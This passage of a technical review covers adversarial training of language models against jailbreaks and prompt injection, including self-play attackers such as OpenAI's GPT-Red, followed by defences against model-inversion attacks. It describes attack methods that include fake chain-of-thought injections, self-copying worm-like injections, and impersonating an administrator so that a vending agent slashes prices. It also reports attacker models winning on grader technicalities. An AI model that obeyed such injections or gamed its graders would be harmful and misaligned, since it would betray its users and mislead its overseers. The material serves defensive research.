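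Ordinary examples in the training data are the main safeguard. Mazeika and colleagues found that without them, R2D2 could produce a model that gave every prompt the same refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues instead penalised any change in Llama 3's predictions on ordinary conversations. This generally worked better than alternating between harmful and ordinary examples. ACT trains the model to keep its original activations on harmless prompts.

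None of these methods fully removes the conflict between robustness and usefulness. With CAPO, a larger ε or a weaker tie to the original model made the model more robust but less useful, and at one extreme it was robust but useless. Shah and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Phi-4-reasoning on whole responses to resist prompt injection. Its accuracy on clean tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%, and settings that preserved accuracy weakened the defence.

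### Comparison with filters and prompts

Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers alongside four defences that leave the model's parameters alone. They measured how much of an attack's original success each defence removed, so 100% means that the attack never worked again. These are the averages over 13 attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
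| Hidden State Guard | Checks a model's activations before it answers | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
| Circuit breakers | Changes the model by training | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |
| LlamaGuard | A second model screens the request | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |
| Aligner | A second model rewrites the answer | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |

Circuit breakers protected both models fairly evenly and added almost no delay, while safety instructions helped only the model that already had good safety training. The activation filter did best on average, but Xu and colleagues did not test it against attacks designed to evade it, and they say such tests are still needed.

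Multi-turn attacks, which lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages, remained difficult for both leading defences to stop. Circuit breakers cut the original success rate of one such attack, ActorBreaker, by 63% on Mistral and 24% on Llama, while the activation filter cut it by 32% and 46%. Xu and colleagues attribute the strength of these attacks partly to safety training data being mostly short, single exchanges. The harmful examples used for R2D2, CAT and ACT are also single requests.

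## Training an attacker and a defender together

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon learns to resist them, but that is little evidence that it will resist others. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models against fixed collections of jailbreaks, and the models soon gave harmless answers to nearly all of them. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave harmful answers to about half of the test jailbreaks from the public WildJailbreak collection.

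A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can pass by learning what those attacks look like, which is easier than learning what makes a request harmful or an instruction unauthorised. The set also stops being useful once the model resists every attack in it. Reinforcement learning works by comparing responses that scored well with responses that scored badly, and by then all the model's responses score the same.

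Training the attacker as well can help with both problems. The attacker is a language model that earns a reward when its attack works on the current defender. Once the defender learns to resist a trick, that trick stops earning rewards, so the attacker has to find another.

### Earlier automated red teams

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions that would make another misbehave. In 2023 Ge and colleagues trained an attacker, trained the target on its attacks, and repeated the cycle. In 2024 Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI worked on making the attacks more varied. OpenAI built an attacker for its Atlas browser in 2025, and CyberScoop reported that it looked for prompt injections that lead an agent through a long harmful task rather than ones that trigger a single wrong tool call.

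When the attacker and defender take turns training, each trains against a fixed opponent and can overfit to it. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker came to use one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and it kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever request it was supposed to disguise. An attacker trained against a defender that was also learning used a wider range of tactics, none in more than 30% of its attacks.

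### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. This is a form of self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. One round looks like this:

```
take a seed request, harmful or harmless
as attacker, the model rewrites it, making a harmful request look innocent
    or a harmless one look harmful
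as defender, the model answers the rewritten request
a judge model labels the request (harmful or not) and the answer (harmful or not, refusal or not)
update the model on the rewards for both roles
```

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker gets the same points with the signs reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker gets a separate reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless when it rewrites them, which keeps the mix of the two balanced.

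Liu and colleagues proved that the defender would give no harmful answers at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the score below zero, so there can be no such prompt. The guarantee covers only answers that the judge scores as harmful, and actual training may never reach an equilibrium.

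Self-RedTeam made attacks less successful, but many still worked. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while that of X-Teaming, an attack that takes several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5% after similar training on fixed attacks. On DAN, another collection of jailbreaks, the two methods had nearly the same attack success rate (10.6% with self-play and 10.4% with fixed attacks).

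Self-play avoided serious over-refusal. Liu and colleagues also applied latent adversarial training to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but it answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 92.4% before training and 94.8% with Self-RedTeam. Using their own method on a different Llama model and different requests, Sheshadri and colleagues had found much less over-refusal, so the result probably depends heavily on the settings.

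### Two models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, objected to both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. They argued that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time:

```
attacker ρ:  maximise  average of R_att  −  β · KL( ρ, ρ_ref )
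defender π:  maximise  average of R_def  −  β · KL( π, π_ref )
```

R_att and R_def are the two rewards, and the KL terms keep each model close to a frozen starting copy, so that the attacks remain readable text. The game would be zero-sum if R_att were equal to −R_def. Paulus and colleagues rejected that choice because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They gave the attacker a more specific aim, which is to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other:

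| Original request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steer the user to safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to turn the request away |

The judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparisons. If a rewritten request no longer means the same as the original, it automatically loses to one that does.

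Paulus and colleagues then attacked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and two defended versions of it:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ASR@10 | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame is much stronger than Self-RedTeam against attacks in ordinary prose, the kind it trains on, but no better against GCG. Its effect on over-refusal varied by model. The Qwen model still answered 94.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that were written to look suspicious, but for a Llama model the figure fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

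The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, and the results complicate the case for a trained attacker. These are success rates for fixed sets of jailbreaks:

| Version of the Qwen model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
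| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest parameters instead of a running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row concerns AdvGame's use of a running average of the models' recent parameters to generate attacks and answers for training, which makes training steadier. On these tests, a trained attacker helped, but a reliable judge and stable training helped more. A fixed benchmark may understate the value of a trained attacker, though, because the attacker is meant to prepare the defender for attacks that change.

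Each training run used 16 high-end GPUs for at most 48 hours. SecPO's developers considered attackers trained by reinforcement learning almost infeasible outside the largest companies. That seems too pessimistic for models of this size and for jailbreaks, where a round is one request and one answer, but agent tasks take many more steps.

### Tasks that a program can grade

Attackers graded by a judge model may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks that a short Python program can grade. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN" or "always answer in valid JSON", and an empty slot where the attacker writes a lower-ranked message. The program checks only whether the defender followed the high-ranked instruction, so the attacker cannot change what counts as a correct answer.

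The tasks are deliberately easy, because the attacker could win on hard tasks by making them harder still, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The model would then fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction hierarchy. Some tasks also penalise over-refusal. In one, the system prompt gives a password and says it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. When the team left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

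The attacker in IH-Challenge is a frozen model without safety training. It tests draft attacks on the current defender, checks whether they passed the grader, and revises them. The attacks therefore get harder as the defender improves, although the attacker learns nothing from one task to the next.

Guo and colleagues used the tasks to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on a fixed set of agent injections rose from 44% to 100%. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

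People who could revise their attacks could still break the trained model. The team hired 127 remote workers and offered bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task, split among those who succeeded. The workers broke the original model on 36.2% of their assignments and the trained model on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per assignment against the trained model and 33 against the original. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, their success rate against the trained model fell to 7.1%.

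Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate rose as training went on. The defender evidently had weaknesses that the frozen attacker had not found. Guo and colleagues left open what would happen if both sides trained at once, and suggested that doing this at scale might require rewards computed by programs.

### What GPT-Red sees and may change

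OpenAI took that step at the scale of a commercial model with GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, making it the largest safety training run any developer has documented. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it was trained to attack.

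In a typical indirect injection task, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. For example, it might replace a search result or edit a market report that the agent downloaded for a slide presentation. It is not allowed to change files that the agent treats as instructions from its user. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace.

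GPT-Red has black-box access to the defender, with a limited number of queries. It writes a draft attack to a file and submits the file through a query tool. The tool inserts the draft where the attack belongs, runs the defender, and returns a record of what the defender did and comments from judge models. It often also returns the probability of each token in the defender's output. GPT-Red therefore gets more information about the defender than most real attackers could.

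GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants of an attack at once. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. To measure how much the query tool helps, OpenAI gave it to an attacker with no special training. For the same number of queries, revising one attack in response to feedback worked better than making independent attempts, especially when there were many queries.

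An attacker trained this hard to win will cheat if it can, for instance by editing something that no outsider could reach. Programs and judge models therefore check that each attack stays within its limits, such as a maximum length or the expected format of a tool's output. For jailbreaks, they also reject requests that only ask the model to translate harmful material already in the request, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

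The checks do not catch everything. In tasks based on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's attackers often won on technicalities. One system prompt banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. Another attack asked for JSON with at least 50 nested levels, so that the defender would get the number of brackets wrong. Training on such cases does little for security, and the cases show that a grader written in code can also be exploited.

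### One round of training

GPT-Red and its defenders repeat seven steps:

```
1. choose a task: a conversation, a set of files and one defender model
2. choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve,
   and tell the attacker what it is allowed to know
3. let the attacker test drafts on the defender, then submit one final attack
4. check that the attack is valid (if not, the reward is 0)
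5. insert the final attack and let the defender continue from that point
6. compute the rewards for both sides
7. update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning
```

The trial queries in step 3 do not count towards the rewards. The attack has to work again in step 5, on a new run of the defender, so one lucky trial is not enough.

For indirect injections, the attacker earns its reward by achieving the malicious goal with a valid attack. The defender has to ignore the injection and also complete the user's task:

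| What the agent does | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and completes the task | No reward | Reward |
| Ignores the injection but abandons the task | No reward | No reward |
| Follows the injection | Reward | No reward |

The middle row discourages over-refusal. In direct injection tasks, where a program can check the answer, the attacker and defender often get opposite rewards. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

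OpenAI ran smaller experiments with a single type of task to study how the two sides develop. The attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a strategy, dropped when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system prompt came early, and more elaborate attacks came later. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly all versions of the defender, so the attacker was improving overall rather than replacing old strategies with new ones. Defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust to held-out attacks than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, with or without the query tool.

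### Why GPT-Red has many opponents

When OpenAI trained an attacker against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning encourages this because, if one trick works on most tasks, the attacker gets most of its rewards from that trick, uses it more and more, and stops exploring. A defender that is also learning will eventually resist the trick, but until then it trains on little else.

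When an attacker trains against several defenders that are robust to different attacks, no single attack works on all of them. The attacker does better if it first finds out what kind of model it is facing and then looks for that model's weaknesses. OpenAI tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to its opponent. This ability is useful for training the next model, whose weaknesses nobody knows in advance.

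### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

An attacker also needs a wide variety of situations to practise in, and writing them by hand would be slow. OpenAI reused the tasks it already had for training its models to be capable. The program pauses an agent during a task, just before it reads something from an outside source, and lets the attacker edit what it will read. If the task is to answer a question from the web, the attacker might rewrite one page. The task already has its own scoring, so developers can tell whether the agent still completed it.

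The tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to arbitrary software functions, and coding. For agents that look at a screen, GPT-Red can alter a limited region of a page, such as a banner advertisement. It can also use an image generator to produce a document containing an instruction. In one example, it made a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address. An image that replaces a real one must preserve the facts the agent needs for the user's task.

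This approach lets the attacks cover new uses of the product, because when OpenAI adds training tasks for a new kind of work, it can convert those too. The direct injection tasks are an expanded version of IH-Challenge, with more languages and more kinds of instruction, and some use a language model as the grader.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a copy of the public injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

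Part of this lead comes from the query tool rather than from GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. With the tool, it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI also says that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

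### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red's own training had finished. The attacker therefore no longer changed in response to the model it was helping to train. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for several previous models. The main results for GPT-5.6 are these:

| Test | Attacks made for GPT-5.6? | Result |
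|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | No | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Yes | 0.05% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | No | None succeeded |
| Saved "fake chain-of-thought" attacks | No | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |

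OpenAI chose the held-out attacks by strength rather than at random. It ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked them by success rate. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, to see whether the model could resist attacks stronger than any it trained on. With a random split, most test attacks would have closely resembled training attacks of similar strength, so a good score might have meant only that the model had learned to recognise familiar attacks.

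The test is demanding, but the ranking depends on which defender OpenAI used to rank the attacks. GPT-Red adapts its attacks to its opponent, so some attacks in the stronger half may never have been especially strong against GPT-5.6. Both halves also come from the same attacker and probably share patterns. Keeping the strongest attacks out of training presumably makes the trained model somewhat less robust.

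The held-out datasets and domain are better evidence of general robustness. OpenAI excluded one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, from training. It also excluded agentic coding entirely, so GPT-5.6 was tested on a kind of work where it had never trained against injections. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, which shows that its robustness generalised, but nearly half may still have worked on the hardest set. Some of those failures may be grading errors, since OpenAI notes that mislabelled and ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score.

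The rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, and GPT-Red could test and revise its attack during each one. Someone who made ten independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards that its products include, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, and the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the paper's most striking result. However, the rise can't be attributed to GPT-Red alone, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in many other ways. The test attacks also came from an attacker that specialised in this one method. The smaller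 experiments, which compared different attackers directly, are better evidence that self-play helps.

The perfect score against human attacks is the least informative result because the attacks were not adaptive. OpenAI reused attacks that people had written for earlier models, without changing them. IH-Challenge shows how much this can matter. Its trained GPT-5-Mini had a perfect score on fixed injections, but paid workers still broke it on 11.7% of their assignments.

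Nearly all the harder tests therefore rely on GPT-Red or its relatives, which also generated the training attacks. This overlap is less of a problem because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 in two of the tests and had easily outperformed the human competitors at attacking GPT-5.1. But any class of attack that GPT-Red never discovers will be missing from both the training and the tests, so the scores will look just as good even if the model is vulnerable to it. Testing in new domains does not solve this problem, because the attacks still come from the same source.

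OpenAI reports that the training left ordinary capabilities intact and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests, though its announcement includes no scores for either. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks, so the results for text injections may not carry over to those. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the company reports a separate effort on jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

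### Work since GPT-Red

Researchers are still looking for ways to evolve attacks with less compute. *CoDeL* (September 2026) keeps a population of injections and improves them through a tree search in which a language model mutates and combines earlier attacks. After each round of search, it trains a small add-on to the defender and leaves the original parameters frozen. The training data includes both attacked and clean versions of agent tasks, which should discourage the defender from treating every tool result as an attack.

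*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a different kind of injection, found in OpenAI's later work with GPT-Red. It gets an agent to do something harmful and also to copy the injection into its own output, such as an email or a shared file. Another agent that reads the output could then copy the injection again, much as a computer worm spreads. GPT-Red found the first case in June, and OpenAI disclosed the class of injections in September. The experiments used GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, all in simulation, and the published examples show only one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents. OpenAI has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, so that future defenders will be trained against such attacks before release.

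## Training against a simulated inversion attacker

Training against an attacker that learns is also useful for defending against model inversion. Here the attacker is a reconstruction model, or decoder, and the main model has to learn its task while giving the decoder too little information for accurate reconstruction.

### The reconstruction game

Let x be a private input, y its label, and z whatever the model releases about x, such as its confidence scores or the activations of an early layer. The decoder D turns z into a reconstruction D(z), and a score S measures how closely the reconstruction resembles x. The two sides then have these aims:

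```
decoder:  choose D to maximise   S( D(z), x )
model:    choose θ to minimise   task loss(θ, x, y)  +  λ · S( D(z), x )
```

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for privacy. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. With a very large λ, the best choice for the model is to release nothing informative, which also makes it useless. Training alternates between two updates:

```
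take a batch of private inputs x with labels y
z ← what the model releases for x
update D to raise S( D(z), x ), with the model fixed
update θ to lower task loss + λ · S( D(z), x ), with D fixed
```

In training against evasion, PGD computes a new attack on each image at every training step. The decoder instead keeps its parameters from one batch to the next and improves gradually, so at any moment it may be a poor attacker. The model can also learn to beat this particular decoder by rearranging the private information into a form the decoder cannot yet read. A fair test therefore has to train a new decoder on the finished model, as a real attacker would.

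### Purifying confidence scores

A face classifier usually returns a confidence score for every person it was trained to recognise. These scores contain some information about the photograph, and an attacker who sees them can train a decoder to reconstruct a face from them. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao et al., 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the purifier, to rewrite the classifier's scores before release.

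The purifier is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. It tends to keep the patterns that many score lists share and lose the small variations that distinguish one photograph from another. If p is the list of scores for photograph x, G the purifier and H the simulated attacker's decoder, the objectives are

```
decoder H:   minimise   ‖ x − H(G(p)) ‖²
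purifier G:  minimise   change to the scores  +  penalty for changing the top class
                        −  α · ‖ x − H(G(p)) ‖²
```

Here α does the job of λ. Yang and colleagues updated G and H in turn on each batch, using photographs that the classifier had not trained on, and discarded H afterwards. They then measured the error of an attacker's decoder, with and without H in training:

| Dataset | No purifier | Purifier trained without H | Purifier trained with H |
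|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (faces of 530 people) | 0.0114 | 0.0443 | 0.0448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4357 | 1.4785 | 1.4941 |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 0.1426 | 0.1518 | 0.1521 |

The datasets use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row. On FaceScrub the attacker's error roughly quadrupled, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 77.5%. Nearly all of the increase in error came from the autoencoder, and adding the simulated attacker raised it by another 0.0005. On CIFAR-10 the simulated attacker accounted for a larger share of the improvement, about a quarter, but the total improvement was small. A larger simulated decoder raised the error on FaceScrub slightly, to 0.0463.

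The purifier also needs suitable training data. When Yang and colleagues trained the FaceScrub purifier on CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 50.3%.

Wen and colleagues later added noise to the scores instead, using a decoder's gradients to choose noise that would spoil its reconstructions without changing the predicted label. Zhou and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker cut the reconstruction error on this defence to 0.0271, which removed much of the gain. Noise chosen to confuse one decoder is a kind of evasion attack on it, and an attacker can train a new decoder on noisy examples.

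### Protecting activations during training

Activations usually reveal much more than confidence scores do. In split federated learning, several clients train one model without pooling their data. Each client runs the first few layers on its own images and sends the activations to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns gradients. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) starts by replacing the clients' copies of the first few layers with their average.

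*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) treats the server as an attacker that follows the protocol but keeps every activation it receives. The server knows the parameters of the clients' layers, because it could join as a client itself, and it can train a decoder on images similar to the clients' own. The paper excludes servers that break the protocol, because one that sends back manipulated gradients could neutralise any defence.

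The reconstruction game must run on the clients, because only they have the original images to compare with the reconstructions. Each client trains its own decoder. The score S is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The task loss trains both the client's and the server's layers, but the penalty λ · S affects only the client's.

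This training alone did not balance accuracy and privacy well, partly because the activations are so large. In the main experiment, the client runs the first two layers of an 11-layer image classifier. These layers turn a 32-by-32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, into 128 grids of 8 by 8. That makes 8,192 numbers, more than enough to encode the whole picture. Li and colleagues therefore added a bottleneck, in which one layer reduces the 128 grids to 8 and another expands them to 128 again, so everything the server learns about the picture passes through 512 numbers.

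The decoder's penalty determines which information the bottleneck drops. With a bottleneck alone, the best attacker's error on CIFAR-100 was 0.013, at an accuracy of 63.4%. The full method improved on this by raising both the attacker's error and the accuracy.

### Pre-training and transfer

Two problems remain if clients train against a simulated attacker from the beginning. The first is that running a strong decoder takes a lot of computation. The largest one tested needed 76.2 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 21.5 million for the client's own layers. Clients are often phones or other small devices, which is why they send most of the work to a server.

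The early epochs are also exposed, because the model gains resistance gradually, as it does accuracy. Every training image passes through the client's layers in the first epoch, and the server keeps what it receives, so protection gained by epoch 200 does not help those images.

ResSFL deals with both problems by moving the hard part elsewhere:

```
1. an expert with enough computing power trains a model on another dataset,
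   with a bottleneck and a strong simulated decoder
2. every client starts from the expert's early layers
3. the clients train on their own task, with a low learning rate for those layers
   and a small decoder that they update only once every 5 steps
```

The clients' layers are therefore resistant before they see any private data. Li and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10, transferred the layers to CIFAR-100, and compared three ways of handling them:

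| Treatment of the client's layers | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.5% | 0.005 |
| Expert's layers, frozen | 62.4% | 0.077 |
| Expert's layers, low learning rate only | 67.9% | 0.022 |
| Expert's layers, low learning rate and small decoder | 67.5% | 0.050 |

ResSFL, in the last row, is one point less accurate than undefended split learning and needs about 27% more computation on the client. In tests at several stages between the first and last epochs, the error stayed above the team's target of 0.02.

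The error is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed colour values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Its square root gives a typical difference. An error of 0.005 means that colour values are off by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255, and the picture looks like a slightly blurred copy. At 0.050 they are off by about 0.22, or 57 steps. Someone with no information who guessed mid-grey everywhere would have an error of 0.083 if colour values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

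ResSFL's reconstructions are poor, but they may still preserve outlines or large patches of colour. Their average SSIM was 0.547, well above what an unrelated picture would score. Average error is also a weak guide to whether a person could recognise a face or read a number plate. Two reconstructions can have the same error even if one is evenly noisy and the other is sharp everywhere except the background.

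Transfer worked less well on other data. On photographs of house numbers, ResSFL reached an error of 0.045 with almost no loss of accuracy. On FaceScrub, the most sensitive of the datasets, the error was only 0.021 and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.003. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 also failed, with an error of 0.005. Li and colleagues suggest that resistance is harder to achieve on CIFAR-10, so layers resistant on CIFAR-10 stay resistant on CIFAR-100, but not the reverse. A developer would have to check whether resistance transfers to each new dataset.

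### When the real decoder is stronger

Protection depends heavily on the strength of the simulated decoder. When Li and colleagues trained from scratch with their smallest decoder, its reconstructions stayed poor, so the penalty did little to reduce the image information the model exposed, and a larger decoder could still rebuild the images. Training with the largest decoder did protect the images, but without the bottleneck it required a high λ and greatly reduced accuracy.

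Weak decoders are also a problem in evaluation, because they make defences look stronger than they are. An earlier defence, which penalises statistical dependence between images and activations, had a reconstruction error of 0.051 against the smallest decoder but 0.019 against the best of the four tested. ResSFL's error fell from 0.072 to 0.050 in the same comparison.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, later attacked ResSFL on CIFAR-100 with a bigger decoder. They found a reconstruction error of 0.0052 on test images, about what Li and colleagues had measured with no defence. ResSFL did better on CIFAR-10 in the same tests, with an error of 0.024. Their setup differed from Li's, and their attacker had the whole training set, whereas Li's had only the validation images. Even so, the two measurements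 of ResSFL on CIFAR-100 differ tenfold, so a single reconstruction error is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

An attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) reduced the CIFAR-100 error further, to 0.0020. A GAN pairs a generator that produces images with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the attacker's reconstructions towards realistic pictures. On CIFAR-10, the GAN attack did no better than the plain decoder.

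Developers can run GAN-based attacks on their own models during training, as "shadow attacks". GAN-ID, a defence that Zhou and colleagues describe, uses these attacks to create decoys for people in the training set, whose faces an attacker might otherwise reconstruct from the classifier's parameters. The developer generates fake faces and trains the classifier to associate them with the protected person's label, so that an attacker who tries to reconstruct that person's face recovers a fake one. Further loss terms make the real photographs harder to recover and keep the classifier accurate at its ordinary task.

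GAN-ID protects only one class and needs public data. A classifier that accepts fake faces under a real person's name could also be a security problem. Simpler methods can also work well against this kind of attack. Negative label smoothing, which changes the target labels in training and needs no simulated attacker, cut one attack's accuracy on FaceScrub by 80% and reduced test accuracy by about 3.4%.

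### Measuring leakage without a decoder

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Breakable Is Privacy* that adversarial training against inversion works less well against advanced attacks, makes later fine-tuning harder, and gives attackers a method they can copy to improve their own decoders. Adding noise or dropping activations often fails too, they say, because a decoder trained on the damaged activations learns to repair them. Their alternative, SiftFunnel, directly penalises correlations between images and activations and narrows the client's layers into a funnel. They report about 30% more reconstruction error than the best earlier defence, with an average accuracy loss of 3%.

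Other researchers keep the game but measure mutual information, the amount that knowing z reduces uncertainty about x. Inf2Guard, a framework published in 2024, trains representations to share little mutual information with private data while keeping what the task needs. Low mutual information limits every decoder, whereas a low similarity score may only reflect a bad one. But nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by training another network, which may be as weak as a bad decoder.

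Xia and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence with conditional entropy maximisation (CEM). The conditional entropy H(x | z) is the uncertainty about the input that remains after someone has seen z. They proved that the average squared error of any attacker is at least

```
exp( 2 · H(x | z) / d )  /  (2πe)
```

where d is the number of values in the input. One more bit of uncertainty per value raises this minimum fourfold.

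To raise H(x | z), CEM adds a little random noise to the activations and groups them into clusters, three for each class. It then penalises the spread within each cluster relative to the noise:

```
CEM loss = sum over clusters j of   π_j · ( −log π_j  +  ½ · log( |Σ_j + Σ_p| / |Σ_p| ) )
```

Here π_j is the share of activations in cluster j, Σ_j describes their spread, and Σ_p describes the spread of the noise. The bars stand for the determinant, which measures the volume of a spread.

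A case with one number shows why this works. Suppose an image has a private detail that the task does not need, and the detail follows a bell curve with variance 1. The model releases w times the detail, plus noise with variance 0.01. The best possible decoder then has an error of 0.01 / (w² + 0.01):

| Strength w | Spread term in the loss | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 0.01 |
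| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Because of the noise, shrinking the detail makes it unrecoverable, however large the decoder. Without the noise, a decoder could recover the detail perfectly at any strength above zero by dividing by w.

Xia and colleagues tested CEM, which supplements other defences, by adding it to seven of them on four image datasets. The average reconstruction error rose by between 12.9% and 48.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the images came from the training set, and accuracy barely changed. For ResSFL on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 0.0052 to 0.0095 against the plain decoder and from 0.0020 to 0.0046 against the GAN. These relative gains are large, but an image reconstructed with an error of 0.0046 is still recognisable.

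The proof doesn't guarantee a minimum error for a real system. Calculating that minimum requires the total entropy of natural photographs, which nobody knows, so the team used a stand-in value. The calculation also assumes that activations form bell-shaped clusters. Training with the loss can reduce leakage, but the evidence that it has fallen far enough still comes from attacks with decoders.

### Language models split between a device and a server

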